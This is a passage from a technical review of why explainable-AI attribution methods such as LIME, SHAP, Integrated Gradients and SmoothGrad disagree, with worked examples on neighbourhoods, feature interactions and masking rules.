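Some independent evidence suggests that DeepLIFT performs badly on transformers. In *DocXEval*, Saifullah, Dembinsky and colleagues (2026) tested 13 explanation methods on four document-processing transformers, using Captum's implementations for part of the work. DeepLIFT was among the lowest-ranked methods on most of their quality measures, while Integrated Gradients was among the four best for faithfulness.

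However, agreement also falls in pairs that don't involve DeepLIFT. In the means of Neely and colleagues, the six pairs with DeepLIFT or Deep-SHAP average 0.44 for the BiLSTM and 0.09 for DistilBERT. The remaining two pairs, LIME with Integrated Gradients and LIME with Grad-SHAP, fall from 0.39 to 0.16. Even Integrated Gradients and Grad-SHAP, which are nearly the same method, fall from 0.82 to 0.48. Unsuitable rules therefore can't explain why agreement also falls between the other methods, but they could explain part of the drop, and perhaps most of the extreme result on SST-2, where LIME and Integrated Gradients fall only from 0.50 to 0.29.

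### Tables, text and images

Krishna and colleagues used their six measures to compare LIME, KernelSHAP, the gradient, gradient times input, Integrated Gradients and SmoothGrad. They ran the comparison on two datasets, COMPAS, which has 7 features for each defendant, and German Credit, which has 20 for each loan applicant. On each dataset they trained a logistic regression, a neural network and two tree-based models, and they applied the gradient-based methods to the first two. For methods that rely on sampling, they either checked that more samples no longer changed the scores much or used far more samples than recommended. On COMPAS they ran KernelSHAP on all 128 combinations of features, which gives exact Shapley values. Sampling noise therefore probably didn't cause most of the disagreement they found.

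On COMPAS, 10 of the 15 pairs of methods had a negative rank correlation for some of the neural network's predictions. On both tabular datasets, the gradient agreed strongly with SmoothGrad, and gradient times input agreed strongly with Integrated Gradients, but the two pairs agreed poorly with each other. Only the methods in the second pair multiply by the feature's value or its distance from the baseline.

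The same division appeared in logistic regression, where a short calculation shows how it arises. If the model predicts a probability p from a weighted sum of the features, then

gradient: wᵢ · p(1 − p)

gradient times input: xᵢ · wᵢ · p(1 − p)

The factor p(1 − p) is the same for every feature, so the gradient ranks the features by their weights and gives every defendant the same ranking. Gradient times input ranks them by wᵢxᵢ, which differs from person to person. Sarpong and Commey make a similar point about the gradient and KernelSHAP, which compute different quantities, so agreement would be surprising.

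For text, Krishna and colleagues trained an LSTM to sort news articles by topic. They report severe disagreement on all six measures, but some of the values are moderate compared with Neely's DistilBERT results. LIME had a Spearman correlation of roughly 0.4 to 0.6 with the other methods, and KernelSHAP had one of 0.2 to 0.4. The gradient and gradient times input shared 61% of their top 11 words. Since 11 words made up a quarter of the average text, two random rankings would share about 25%.

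On images, one pair of methods agreed very closely and another hardly at all. Krishna and colleagues explained the predictions of the image classifier ResNet-18 for photographs that people had divided into segments, such as objects and background. With these segments as features, LIME and KernelSHAP had a rank correlation of 0.90 and shared 95% of their top features. With single pixels as features, Integrated Gradients and SmoothGrad had a rank correlation of 0.001.

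Krishna and colleagues suggest that disagreement could depend on how finely one divides an image. The experiment can't establish this because the methods changed along with the features. LIME and KernelSHAP fit the same kind of regression with different weights, whereas Integrated Gradients and SmoothGrad belong to opposing groups of gradient-based methods. A stronger hint is that LIME and KernelSHAP agreed less on tables and text than on image segments, so their similarity alone doesn't explain the 0.90.

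### Newer models

Evidence from recent models also suggests weak agreement, but less directly than the experiments of Neely and colleagues. *Integrating attention into explanation frameworks for language and vision transformers* (2025) compared raw attention weights with Shapley interaction values, which measure the joint contribution of several features. In a preliminary look at selected sentences, the correlations were weak and inconsistent. Using the gradient of the output with respect to the attention weights, instead of the weights themselves, gave stronger correlations. These results resemble Jain and Wallace's finding for BiLSTMs, but they may not hold beyond the selected sentences.

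Saifullah and colleagues provide indirect evidence for multimodal models. Their largest model reads a document's text, layout and image together. They scored the quality of each explanation but didn't report correlations between explanations. Some of their tests remove features in ranked order and measure how the prediction changes, so two identical rankings would get the same score. Occlusion clearly outscored several gradient-based methods on these tests, so its rankings must have differed from theirs, but we can't tell from the scores by how much.

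Users can also ask a large language model to explain its own answer. *Can we trust LLM Self-Explanations for Entity Resolution?* (2026) studied models that decide whether two database records describe the same thing. Each model scored the importance of the features and gave a counterfactual, a change to the input that would reverse its decision. With ChatGPT-5 and Llama-3.1, the counterfactuals often changed features that the model hadn't scored highly. Claude-4.6's scores and counterfactuals agreed more. The result extends the pattern of weak agreement to self-explanations, but because it compares two explanations from the same model, it doesn't show whether LIME and Integrated Gradients would agree about a model of this size.

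### What agreement varies with

Methods that share a calculation agree closely more often than methods that share an aim. For both of Neely's models, Grad-SHAP agrees much more with Integrated Gradients, from which it takes its formula, than with Deep-SHAP, which aims at the same Shapley values. Agreement between methods that share a calculation is therefore poor evidence of faithfulness, since they would also share any error in that calculation.

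Agreement also tends to be lower for more complex models. Krishna and colleagues found that methods disagreed at least as much on neural networks as on logistic regression. They suggest that complex models are harder to approximate, so each method may err differently. The much larger difference between the BiLSTM and DistilBERT is harder to interpret. DistilBERT has more layers, but it also learned from a large body of text before Neely and colleagues trained it on their tasks, and it divides the input differently. On SST-2, mean agreement was 0.66 for the BiLSTM and 0.10 for DistilBERT, although they classified nearly the same share of sentences correctly (83% and 84%), so accuracy does not explain the difference.

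Whether the task affects agreement depends on the model. Neely and colleagues report higher agreement for single texts than for pairs. They suggest that this is because a few strongly positive or negative words usually determine the sentiment of a review, but when two words in a pair contradict each other, it is unclear which is more important. For the BiLSTM, agreement averages 0.66 for single texts and 0.27 for pairs, while for DistilBERT it averages 0.10 and 0.11. The BiLSTM's lower agreement for pairs may also come partly from its design rather than from the task itself. It encodes each sentence separately and then multiplies the two representations, whereas DistilBERT reads both sentences as one text. Explanation methods divide the credit for a product in different ways, so the multiplication could lower their agreement.

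The number of features is the least certain influence on agreement. Krishna and colleagues found more disagreement on German Credit than on COMPAS, and more on text than on tables, and suggest that disagreement grows with the number of features. But one of their measures, rank agreement, falls as features are added even when the rankings are random, from 1/7 on COMPAS to 1/20 on German Credit. Neely and colleagues' results allow a better comparison, because SST-2 and IMDb involve the same task on texts of very different lengths. Jain and Wallace give average lengths of 19 and 179 words, and although Neely and colleagues removed the longest reviews, most of the IMDb texts they kept are several times longer than a sentence. Mean agreement is still almost the same on both datasets, at 0.66 for the BiLSTM and about 0.10 for DistilBERT.

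## Each method approximates the model in a different neighbourhood

Krishna and colleagues found that gradient-based methods split into two opposing groups even on logistic regression. Han and colleagues proposed a general cause of such disagreement. They showed that eight common methods all approximate the complex model with a linear one on a set of altered inputs, called the method's neighbourhood, and return the linear model's weights as the attribution. A linear model that fits the complex model well in one neighbourhood may fit it badly in another.

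### One definition for eight methods

Let x be the input to explain and G a class of simple models, in this case linear models with weights w. Random noise ξ from a distribution Z turns x into an altered input, which we can write as x_ξ. Each method then chooses the simple model

g* = the g in G that minimises E[ℓ(f, g, x, ξ)], with ξ drawn from Z

where E is the average over the noise and the loss ℓ measures how far g is from f at the altered input. Han and colleagues call this local function approximation. They accept a loss only if its average is zero exactly when f and g agree on every altered input in the neighbourhood.

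| Method | Altered inputs | Loss |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | x + ξ, with normal noise shrinking to zero | Gradient matching |
| SmoothGrad | x + ξ, with normal noise of fixed size | Gradient matching |
| C-LIME | x + ξ, with normal noise of fixed size | Squared error |
| Gradient times input | ξ · x, with ξ uniform between a and 1, and a approaching 1 | Gradient matching |
| Integrated Gradients | ξ · x, with ξ uniform between 0 and 1 | Gradient matching |
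| LIME | x with random features set to zero, weighted by closeness to x | Squared error |
| KernelSHAP | x with random features set to zero, with Shapley weights | Squared error |
| Occlusion | x with one feature at a time set to zero | Squared error |

C-LIME is a version of LIME for continuous features that adds noise to them instead of masking them. The table assumes a baseline of zero. *Towards Unified Attribution in Explainable AI, Data-Centric AI, and Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) still uses this scheme to relate the eight methods to one another.

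Squared error compares the outputs of f and g, while gradient matching compares their slopes:

ℓ = ‖∇f(x_ξ) − ∇g(x_ξ)‖², with derivatives taken with respect to ξ

For SmoothGrad, the slope of g is w everywhere, so the method minimises the average of ‖∇f(x + ξ) − w‖². The mean of a set of vectors has the smallest average squared distance to them, so w = E[∇f(x + ξ)], which is the SmoothGrad formula. As the noise shrinks, w approaches the gradient at x.

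For Integrated Gradients, the noise multiplies each feature. By the chain rule, the derivative with respect to the multiplier of feature i is xᵢ · ∂f/∂xᵢ, which is why the method multiplies the gradient by the input. Integrated Gradients is the average of this derivative as all the multipliers increase together from 0 to 1.

The choice of loss sometimes makes no difference. Agarwal, Jabbari and colleagues (2021), in *Towards the Unification and Robustness of Perturbation and Gradient Based Explanations*, proved that SmoothGrad and C-LIME converge to the same scores when they use the same normal noise:

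score(i) = cov(aᵢ, f(a)) / σ²

Here a is a random altered input and σ² is the variance of the noise. With enough samples, SmoothGrad and C-LIME give the same explanation, even though SmoothGrad uses only derivatives and C-LIME uses only outputs. Agarwal and colleagues also proved that if the gradient of f never exceeds M in size, the scores change by at most M/(2σ) per unit of distance between inputs. More noise therefore gives a stronger guarantee of stability, but the explanations then describe a wider region around the input.

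A neighbourhood doesn't have to be close to the input. In *GLIME*, Tan, Tian and Li (2023) measured how far LIME's altered images lie from the original photographs in ImageNet, a large image collection. The typical distance was about 0.7 times the length of the original image's vector of pixel values, as one would expect from blacking out half the image at random (√½ ≈ 0.71). LIME gives distant samples less weight, but Tan and colleagues argue that an explanation built from distant samples can't be local. They also point out that all the samples lie on the side of the input that faces the baseline. Sarpong and Commey list which neighbourhood counts as local among five choices that underlie attribution methods and that users rarely see.

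### Two slopes of one curve

A function with two features shows how the neighbourhood alone can reverse a ranking. Take

f = x² + 1.5z

at the point (1, 1). The gradient is (2x, 1.5), so it scores x at 2 and z at 1.5 and ranks x first. Integrated Gradients averages the slopes on the way from zero. The slope of x² rises steadily from 0 to 2, with an average of 1, so x scores 1, z scores 1.5, and z ranks first. Both inputs equal 1, so multiplying by them has no effect on the result.

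Neither score is a mistake. The table compares x² with the two straight lines that have these slopes and meet it at x = 1.

| x | x² | Line with slope 2 | Line with slope 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | −1 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 0 | 0.50 |
| 0.9 | 0.81 | 0.80 | 0.90 |
| 1.1 | 1.21 | 1.20 | 1.10 |

Someone who wants to know the effect of a small change in x needs the slope of 2, while someone who wants to know how much x has added since zero needs the slope of 1. The line with that slope is still wrong by 0.25 at its midpoint.

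We can also move gradually from one answer to the other by running the multiplier from a to 1 instead of from 0 to 1. Then x scores 1 + a and z still scores 1.5, so x ranks above z once a exceeds 0.5, but nothing in the function makes 0.5 the correct boundary.

### The groups found in experiments

At (1, 1), gradient times input sides with the gradient, because its neighbourhood is also tiny. At (1, 2) the multiplication matters too:

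| Method | x | z | First |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient, SmoothGrad, C-LIME | 2 | 1.5 | x |
| Gradient times input | 2 | 3 | z |
| Integrated Gradients, LIME, KernelSHAP, Occlusion | 1 | 3 | z |

These rankings match the two groups that Krishna and colleagues observed on tabular data. Han and colleagues found the same division on two further datasets, one for predicting a country's life expectancy from 20 health and economic features, and one of home-equity credit applications with 24 features. For 100 test points in each, they compared the standard implementations of seven methods with versions they built from their own definition. Each method was closest to its counterpart. SmoothGrad and the gradient formed one cluster, and LIME, KernelSHAP, Occlusion, Integrated Gradients and gradient times input formed the other.

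These results test the effect of multiplying by the input more than the effect of curvature. On the credit data, Han's neural networks were right 75% of the time and logistic regression 74%. On life expectancy, the networks' squared error was only about 16% lower than that of linear regression. The networks may therefore have been almost linear, and for a linear model one cluster of methods returns wᵢ and the other returns wᵢxᵢ.

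The groups are less clear for other kinds of data. On news articles, Krishna and colleagues found generally high rank correlations among the gradient-based methods, with Integrated Gradients agreeing least with the rest. On the pixels of photographs, nearly all the gradient-based methods disagreed strongly. This is consistent with the framework, since SmoothGrad matches the gradient only if the noise is small compared with the distance over which the slope changes. But the framework can't predict how much two methods will disagree without information about the shape of f.

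### The no free lunch theorem

Han and colleagues concluded that no explanation can be best in every neighbourhood, and stated this as a theorem. They first define the distance between the complex model and the class of simple ones:

d(f, G) = min over g in G of max over u of ℓ(f, g, 0, u)

where u runs over all possible inputs. It is the largest loss of the simple model whose largest loss is smallest. The theorem says that if an explanation g* has a loss of at most ε throughout a neighbourhood Z₁, there always exists another neighbourhood Z₂ in which its largest loss is at least d(f, G).

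Let u* be the input at which g* has its largest loss, and let Z₂ be the straight line from x to u*. Since Z₂ contains u*, the largest loss of g* in Z₂ is its largest loss anywhere. This loss is at least d(f, G), because g* is in G and, by the definition of d(f, G), no model in G has a largest loss below this distance.

In the example, suppose x can take any value from 0 to 2 and the loss is the absolute error. The straight line with the smallest maximum error in approximating x² is 2x − 0.5, which is wrong by 0.5 at 0, 1 and 2, so d(f, G) = 0.5. The gradient's line, 2x − 1, is wrong by 1 at both ends, as the theorem requires. If x can only vary from 0.9 to 1.1, the distance falls to 0.005 and the guaranteed error is negligible.

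The theorem is weaker than its name suggests. Its proof never uses Z₁ or ε, so the theorem applies equally to explanations that fit badly everywhere. Z₂ can extend as far as necessary to include a point where the explanation fits badly, whether or not anyone would want to explain the model there. The theorem also bounds only the largest loss, while the methods minimise the average loss, which can stay small if such points are rare. If f is linear, d(f, G) is zero, so the theorem guarantees only that the loss is at least zero.

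A bad fit also doesn't imply a different ranking. For f = x² + 0.5z at (1, 1), the distance d(f, G) is the same as before. The gradient gives 2 for x and 0.5 for z, and Integrated Gradients gives 1 and 0.5, so both rank x first. The theorem therefore can't explain by itself why rankings disagree, and the worked example is better evidence that the neighbourhood matters.

Han and colleagues infer that looking for the best explanation is futile without specifying a neighbourhood. They argue that, given a neighbourhood and a loss, the best explanation is the one that minimises that loss. This is reasonable if the aim is to approximate the function, but the theorem leaves open whether there is a right neighbourhood for a given purpose.

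*When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?* (Günther, Szabados and colleagues, 2025) proved a stronger limit on what an explanation of one point reveals about others. Suppose a user knows the prediction at x and the class of functions the model belongs to. The paper calls an explanation informative if, on a random sample of other inputs, it can rule out some pattern of predictions that the user would otherwise consider possible.

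Gradients are informative for linear functions, because the gradient and one prediction determine the function. They become completely uninformative if the function can have tiny wiggles around a straight line. The proof changes the function in a very small region around x, which can give the gradient any value without changing the predictions on the sample. Limiting the size of the gradient isn't enough to prevent this, and the rate at which the gradient changes must be limited too.

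SHAP uses points further from the input but has the same problem. Günther and colleagues proved that it is informative for decision trees only if their depth is limited. With unlimited depth, it is uninformative even for sums of one-feature trees, although for these sums it correctly returns each feature's contribution relative to its average. An explanation can therefore be correct and still support no firm conclusion about other inputs. These results cover every function in a class, and a trained model may be much smoother than the worst of them.

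### Binary and continuous perturbations

To illustrate their theorem, Han and colleagues tested the rankings in two neighbourhoods. For 100 test points, they changed the k features that each method ranked lowest and recorded the absolute change in the prediction, which should be small if the ranking is good. In the binary test they set the features to zero, and in the continuous test they added normal noise, averaging over 100 random draws per point. They also ran both tests on the k highest-ranked features, where the change should be large.

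LIME, KernelSHAP, Occlusion, Integrated Gradients and gradient times input did best in the binary test, while SmoothGrad and the gradient did best in the continuous one. This held for both datasets and all the models, including linear regression.

That last case shows that the experiment doesn't depend on the theorem, which doesn't apply to linear models. Setting feature i to zero in a linear model changes the output by wᵢxᵢ, and adding noise ξᵢ changes it by wᵢξᵢ. Rankings by wᵢxᵢ therefore do better on the first test, and rankings by wᵢ do better on the second. The experiment still supports Han and colleagues' practical warning that the kind of perturbation used in a test largely determines which method wins.

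### Recovering a known model

Han and colleagues also proposed a criterion, model recovery, for choosing among the methods. If the complex model belongs to the class of simple models, some choice of noise distribution should make the method return that model exactly. For example, if f is linear, the explanation should consist of its weights.

For f = 3x + 2z at the point (1, 4), SmoothGrad, the gradient and C-LIME return the weights, 3 and 2. The other five methods return 3 and 8, the weights multiplied by the inputs, and so fail the criterion. Han and colleagues confirmed this pattern on linear regression for life expectancy and logistic regression for credit.

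They attribute the failure to the loss. The five methods compare f at the altered input with g at the noise ξ itself, which strictly also violates the framework's requirement that both models receive the same input. Occlusion departs further from the framework because it fits g to the drop in the prediction instead of the prediction itself. Evaluating g at the altered input would fix Integrated Gradients but remove its final multiplication by the input.

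The same repair doesn't always work for methods that switch features on and off. If f = sin(πx) and the input is x = 1, the output is 0 with or without the feature, so Occlusion gives the feature a score of 0. Yet the function rises to 1 in between and has a slope of −π at the input. Han and colleagues therefore recommend SmoothGrad, the gradient, C-LIME or the repaired versions of Integrated Gradients and gradient times input for continuous features. For features that are either present or absent, they recommend LIME, KernelSHAP or Occlusion. They consider none of the eight methods suitable for discrete features with more than two values.

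Model recovery is a useful check on whether a method finds the weights of a linear model, but the user may not want the weights. In the example, z contributes 8 of the 11 units in the prediction, and a user who asks what produced this prediction could reasonably prefer the scores 3 and 8.

### Methods outside the framework

An approximation of f can depend only on what f computes. DeepLIFT can give different attributions to two networks that compute the same function, so Han and colleagues exclude it, along with layer-wise relevance propagation. Grad-CAM highlights regions of an image by weighting a network's internal feature maps with their average gradients. Han and colleagues exclude it too, because its attributions can be independent of the model it is supposed to explain. Gradients without their signs don't qualify either, because they can't recover negative weights.

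The argument against DeepLIFT also applies to Deep-SHAP, which uses similar rules, and to attention weights, which are internal quantities. Three of the six methods that Neely and colleagues compared are therefore outside the framework, so different neighbourhoods can't fully explain the disagreement they found.

*Understanding and Unifying Fourteen Attribution Methods with Taylor Interactions* (Deng, Zou and colleagues, 2023) covers more methods, including DeepLIFT and Grad-CAM. Expanding the model as a Taylor series around the baseline splits the prediction into effects of single features and effects of several features together. Each method's scores are weighted sums of these effects.

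One of Deng and colleagues' principles is that a feature should receive all of its separate effect. In f = x² + 1.5z at (1, 1), with a baseline of zero, the separate effects of x and z are 1 and 1.5, which are exactly their Integrated Gradients scores. Deng and colleagues find that Integrated Gradients satisfies all their principles, but it fails Han and colleagues' criterion of model recovery on continuous data. The two assessments differ because Han and colleagues want an explanation to return the model's weights, while Deng and colleagues want it to divide up the change in the model's output from the baseline.

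## Feature interactions and correlated features

Methods that all divide the change in a model's output from some reference can still rank the features differently. They may simulate a missing feature in different ways, and may give different amounts of credit for an effect that several features produce together. *Unifying Feature-Based Explanations with Functional ANOVA and Cooperative Game Theory* (Fumagalli, Muschalik and colleagues, 2024) classifies explanation methods by these two choices.

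### How to simulate an absent feature

The function v(S) in the Shapley formula, known as the value function, depends on the masking rule. If X is a random input from the data, the three common rules are:

- Baseline masking: v(S) = f(x_S, x′_rest)
- Marginal masking: v(S) = E[f(x_S, X_rest)]
- Conditional masking: v(S) = E[f(X) | X_S = x_S]

Baseline masking replaces the absent features with fixed values. Marginal masking replaces them with values from randomly chosen rows of the data and averages the predictions. Conditional masking also averages the predictions, but uses only replacement values that occur together with the values of the features still present.

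Marginal and conditional masking differ when features depend on one another. *Asymmetric Shapley values* (2019) gives an example from census data. If a person's marital status is "never married" and the method masks their relationship to the household, marginal masking can fill in "husband", a combination that conditional masking would never produce.

### Separate and joint effects

Functional ANOVA, a tool from statistics, writes a model as a sum of effects of single features, pairs of features, and larger sets:

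f(x) = h∅ + Σ hᵢ + Σ hᵢⱼ + …

Each term is what remains of v(S) after subtracting the terms for all smaller sets inside S:

- h∅ = v(∅), the prediction with every feature masked
- hᵢ = v({i}) − v(∅), the separate effect of feature i
- hᵢⱼ = v({i, j}) − v({i}) − v({j}) + v(∅), the interaction of features i and j

Larger sets of features follow the same pattern, and the terms add up exactly to the prediction. ANOVA is short for "analysis of variance". If the features are independent, the variance of the predictions is the sum of the variances of the terms.

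With d features there are 2 to the power d terms, but an attribution has only d scores. A method must therefore decide what to do with the interactions. Fumagalli and colleagues describe three options, which differ only in a weight w:

score(i) = hᵢ + Σ w · h_S, summed over every set S that contains i and at least one other feature

With w = 0, the feature gets no credit for interactions, and its score is the change in the prediction when it is added to an otherwise empty input. With w = 1, it gets full credit for every interaction it is part of, and its score is the change in the prediction when it is removed from the complete input. With w = 1/|S|, the features in each interaction split the credit equally, which gives the Shapley value.

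Occlusion uses baseline masking and gives each feature full credit for its interactions. PredDiff, which averages over the likely values of a missing feature, also gives full credit but uses conditional masking. SHAP splits the credit equally among the interacting features and has versions with all three kinds of masking. A partial dependence plot, which shows how the average prediction changes as one feature varies, uses marginal masking and gives no credit for interactions.

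### One model, six attributions

Herbinger, Laberge and colleagues (2026), in *GRANITE*, illustrate both choices with the model

f = 3 · X₁ · X₂ + X₃ + 2 · X₄

X₁ has a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1. X₂ and X₃ are each −1 or 1 with equal probability. X₄ has a normal distribution with mean X₃ and variance 1. At the point (2, 1, 1, 1) the prediction is 6 + 1 + 2 = 9, and the average prediction over the data is 0.

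With marginal masking, X₁ has no separate effect, because 3 · 2 · X₂ is 6 half the time and −6 the other half, which averages to zero. X₂ has no separate effect either, because X₁ averages zero. Their interaction accounts for the whole first term, 6. X₃ and X₄ have separate effects of 1 and 2 and don't interact.

With conditional masking, knowing that X₃ is 1 also raises the expected value of X₄ from 0 to 1, so the separate effect of X₃ is 1 + 2 · 1 = 3. Knowing that X₄ is 1 raises the expected value of X₃ to tanh(1), or about 0.76, so the separate effect of X₄ is 2.76. Together the two features still contribute 3, so their interaction is 3 − 3 − 2.76 = −2.76, even though the model just adds them. Such a negative interaction means that the features carry some of the same information.

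| Masking | Credit for interactions | X₁ | X₂ | X₃ | X₄ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Marginal | None | 0 | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| Marginal | Shared | 3 | 3 | 1 | 2 |
| Marginal | Full | 6 | 6 | 1 | 2 |
| Conditional | None | 0 | 0 | 3 | 2.76 |
| Conditional | Shared | 3 | 3 | 1.62 | 1.38 |
| Conditional | Full | 6 | 6 | 0.24 | 0 |

Under marginal masking, X₁ and X₂ are at the bottom of the ranking with no credit and at the top with full credit, and Kendall's tau between the two rankings is −0.5. Switching from marginal to conditional masking reverses the order of X₃ and X₄ under every credit rule. Herbinger and colleagues print the same formula for X₄ under conditional masking with full credit as with no credit, which would give 2.76. The score should be 0 by the definition of full credit, because X₃ = 1 already implies an expected value of 1 for X₄.

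The choice of baseline can matter just as much. A baseline of zero gives the same scores as marginal masking here, although X₂ can never be zero. If the baseline sets X₂ to −1 instead, equal sharing gives X₁ a score of 0 and X₂ a score of 6.

### When the methods must agree

Herbinger and colleagues proved that if two methods use the same masking, the difference between their scores for a feature is a weighted sum of its interactions:

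score₁(i) − score₂(i) = Σ (w₁ − w₂) · h_S

For X₁ under marginal masking, the difference between full and shared credit is (1 − ½) · 6 = 3, as in the table.

They also proved a counterpart for two methods that give the same credit for interactions but use different masking. The difference between the conditional and marginal scores is what the credit rule returns when applied to

δ(S) = E[(r − 1) · f(x_S, X_rest)]

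Here r is the conditional probability density of the absent features' values divided by their marginal density. If the features are independent, r is always 1 and the difference disappears. In the example, δ is 2 when only X₃ is present, which is the gap between X₃'s scores of 3 and 1.

Together these results give conditions under which the methods coincide. Suppose that the model is additive, meaning that it is a sum of functions uᵢ of one feature each. With marginal masking, adding feature i then changes the prediction by

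uᵢ(xᵢ) − E[uᵢ(Xᵢ)]

no matter which other features are present. All three credit rules return this value. If the features are also independent, conditional masking returns it too. Baseline masking gives uᵢ(xᵢ) − uᵢ(x′ᵢ), which is the same only if the baseline corresponds to the average effect of each feature. For a linear model, the mean of the data is such a baseline. For a feature that enters the model as x² and has mean 0 and variance 1, it isn't: at x = 1 the feature scores 1 against a baseline of zero and 0 under marginal masking.

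When features are dependent, credit rules can give a feature different scores even if it enters the model additively. In the example model, X₃ and X₄ enter additively, yet under conditional masking X₃ scores 3, 1.62 or 0.24 depending on the credit rule.

The conditions also apply only to methods that measure contributions by masking. The gradient and Integrated Gradients use different neighbourhoods, so they disagreed even about the additive function x² + 1.5z. Laberge, Pequignot and colleagues (2024), in *Tackling the XAI Disagreement Problem with Regional Explanations*, say that disagreement requires interactions, but their proof covers only three methods, all of which use marginal masking. They measured disagreement by the distance between scores because they found it extremely difficult to prove anything about rankings. But different scores can produce the same ranking, as shared and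 full credit under marginal masking do in the example.

### How much this explains about complex models

Interactions are a plausible reason why methods agree less on complex models, since a neural network can have interactions among any number of features and a linear model has none. Laberge and colleagues point out that when Schwarzschild and colleagues trained networks so that different methods' explanations would agree, the networks tended to become more linear, as the theory would predict.

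Fumagalli and colleagues found strong interactions in a language model trained to judge film reviews. The model scored the sentence "The acting was bad, but the movie enjoyable" at 0.81 on a scale from −1 to 1, compared with 0.54 for the baseline. The sign of the score for the word "but" depended on how interactions were credited. Its effect was negative on its own, but its score was positive with shared or full credit for interactions, because "but" interacts positively with both "bad" and "enjoyable".

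But we can't tell from this how much of the gap between the BiLSTM and DistilBERT comes from interactions. That would require measuring the interactions in both models, which Neely and colleagues didn't do. Several of their methods also fit the framework badly. Fumagalli and colleagues acknowledge that it doesn't fully cover LIME or some gradient-based methods, and attention weights don't come from masking. Integrated Gradients divides interactions among features, but not always equally, as with the product x₁ · x₂². In *Tackling the XAI Disagreement Problem with Adaptive Feature Grouping*, Laberge and Ahmad extend the account to LIME and Integrated Gradients for features sorted into groups, such as image patches. They prove that interactions between the groups cause the disagreement.

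Integrated Gradients and Grad-SHAP agreed much less on DistilBERT than on the BiLSTM. Both methods divide credit for interactions in the same way, so the drop must come from their different baselines or from noise in sampling them. The choice between marginal and conditional masking can't have affected these experiments, since none of the six methods estimates a conditional distribution. Dependence between words could still matter indirectly, because a text with random words masked is unlike anything in the training data.

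Other work supports the general idea but doesn't settle the question. *Toward Understanding the Disagreement Problem in Neural Network Feature Attribution* (2024) argues that methods disagree mainly because they measure effects in different ways, and less because some explain better than others. *From Model Explanation to Data Misinterpretation* (2024) used 81 simulated datasets to compare explanations of trained models with explanations of the functions that generated the data. The match was worse when the data had more interactions, more non-linear terms or stronger correlations between features, while the number of features had a negligible effect. However, the experiment applied the same method to the learned and true functions, so a poor match could mean that the model learned the wrong function. The results therefore aren't direct evidence about two methods that explain the same model.

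### Regions where the methods agree

If interactions cause explanation methods to disagree, explaining the model separately in regions without interactions should make them agree. Laberge and colleagues illustrate this with a model that returns x₀ if x₁ is at least zero and x₂ otherwise. Over the whole dataset, three measures of importance disagree strongly about x₁. The researchers searched for the best place to divide the data and found a threshold of x₁ = 0.02. The measures agree within each of the two resulting regions.

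GRANITE extends this approach to disagreement that comes from masking. It works as follows:

1. Take a sample of the data, usually 1,000 points. For each feature and each pair of points, compute the prediction for an input that has this feature's value from one point and all other values from the other.
2. Consider up to 40 thresholds for every feature. For each one, use the stored predictions to calculate how far apart two chosen explanations would be in the two regions it creates.
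3. Make the split that leaves the least disagreement, and repeat the process within each region.
4. Stop at a maximum depth or when regions become too small, and undo any splits that achieved too little.

Herbinger and colleagues tested GRANITE on hourly rentals from a bike-sharing system, with gradient-boosted trees, a neural network and a random forest. They learned the regions on training data and measured the remaining disagreement on test data. The table gives this remaining disagreement as a percentage of the disagreement without splits, as a range over the three models. A depth of 3 allows up to eight regions.

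| Explanations compared | Depth 1 | Depth 2 | Depth 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full and no credit, single predictions | 26–30 | 10–12 | 3–4 |
| Full and no credit, overall performance | 36–42 | 12–16 | 3–6 |
| Conditional and marginal masking, single predictions | 36–37 | 15–18 | 11–16 |
| Conditional and marginal masking, overall performance | 21–26 | 6–10 | 2–5 |

These large reductions hold on data that GRANITE didn't use to choose the regions. But they are reductions in the distance between scores, which the algorithm minimises, and Herbinger and colleagues don't report rank correlations.

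Part of the agreement also comes from changing the question. In the four-feature example, splitting on X₂ leaves the model 3X₁ + X₃ + 2X₄ in the region where X₂ = 1. Under marginal masking, every credit rule now gives the scores 6, 0, 1 and 2. X₂ scores zero because it is constant in the region, even though the first term would be −6 if X₂ were −1. Splitting on X₃ as well makes conditional and marginal masking agree, and the scores become 6, 0, 0 and 0. The reference is now the region's average prediction of 3 instead of the overall average of 0, so the scores explain only 6 of the 9 units, and the description of the region has to account for the other 3.

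In the bike-sharing data, for example, whether a day is a working day was the second most important feature for performance with marginal masking and full credit. With conditional masking it had no importance, because the day of the week and the list of holidays already determine it. Within GRANITE's regions, it had no importance with either method. Herbinger and colleagues caution that the feature still matters overall, because the algorithm used it to define the regions.

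When effects change smoothly, GRANITE may need many regions. On simulated data from a robot arm with eight joint angles, it produced eight regions, so a user would have 64 curves to inspect instead of eight. Allowing the explanations to include pairs of features reduced this to four regions, but in two of them the explanations still disagreed strongly about one pair. GRANITE works on a sample of the data because its memory use grows with the square of the number of points. Preparing the predictions for 1,000 points with 30 features took less than 10 seconds. All the experiments used tabular data, so we don't know whether a few regions would be enough for a language model.

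Laberge and Ahmad instead put features that interact into the same group and score the group as a whole. They prove that when the groups don't interact with each other, a single explanation is best by every measure of faithfulness they consider. However, scoring whole groups means the user loses the ranking of the features inside each group.

### The dispute over marginal and conditional masking

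Lundberg and Lee defined SHAP with conditional masking. Because this is hard to compute, they approximated it with marginal masking, assuming that the features are independent. In *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI*, Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum (2019) argued that marginal masking is itself the right definition, and that it was a mistake to try to improve SHAP by estimating the conditional distribution more accurately.

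Their main example is the model f = x₁ with two features that are always equal and take the values 0 and 1 with equal probability. At the point (1, 1) the prediction is 1 and the average prediction is ½. Marginal masking gives ½ to x₁ and nothing to x₂. With conditional masking, knowing x₂ is as good as knowing x₁, so each feature gets a Shapley value of ¼, even though the model ignores x₂. Fumagalli and colleagues found the same effect in a simulation with four features, one of which had no influence on the outcome. When the correlation between features was 0.9, conditional masking without credit for interactions gave all four features equally high scores.

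Janzing and colleagues support marginal masking with a causal argument. A model's inputs cause its output, whatever the causal relations in the outside world. To find the effect of some inputs, we can set them and leave the others alone. Setting one input doesn't change the others, even if the quantities they represent are correlated in reality, so the others keep their usual distribution. Marginal masking simulates this intervention, which is why the literature also calls it interventional.

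The argument for conditional masking is that marginal masking, like baseline masking, tests the model on impossible inputs, such as the husband who never married. The model was not trained on such inputs, so its output for them may be meaningless. *Threading the Needle of On and Off-Manifold Value Functions for Shapley Explanations* (2022) gives the example of a classifier that tends to label any image with many random black pixels as a dog. This tendency would affect the explanation of every real photograph of a dog.

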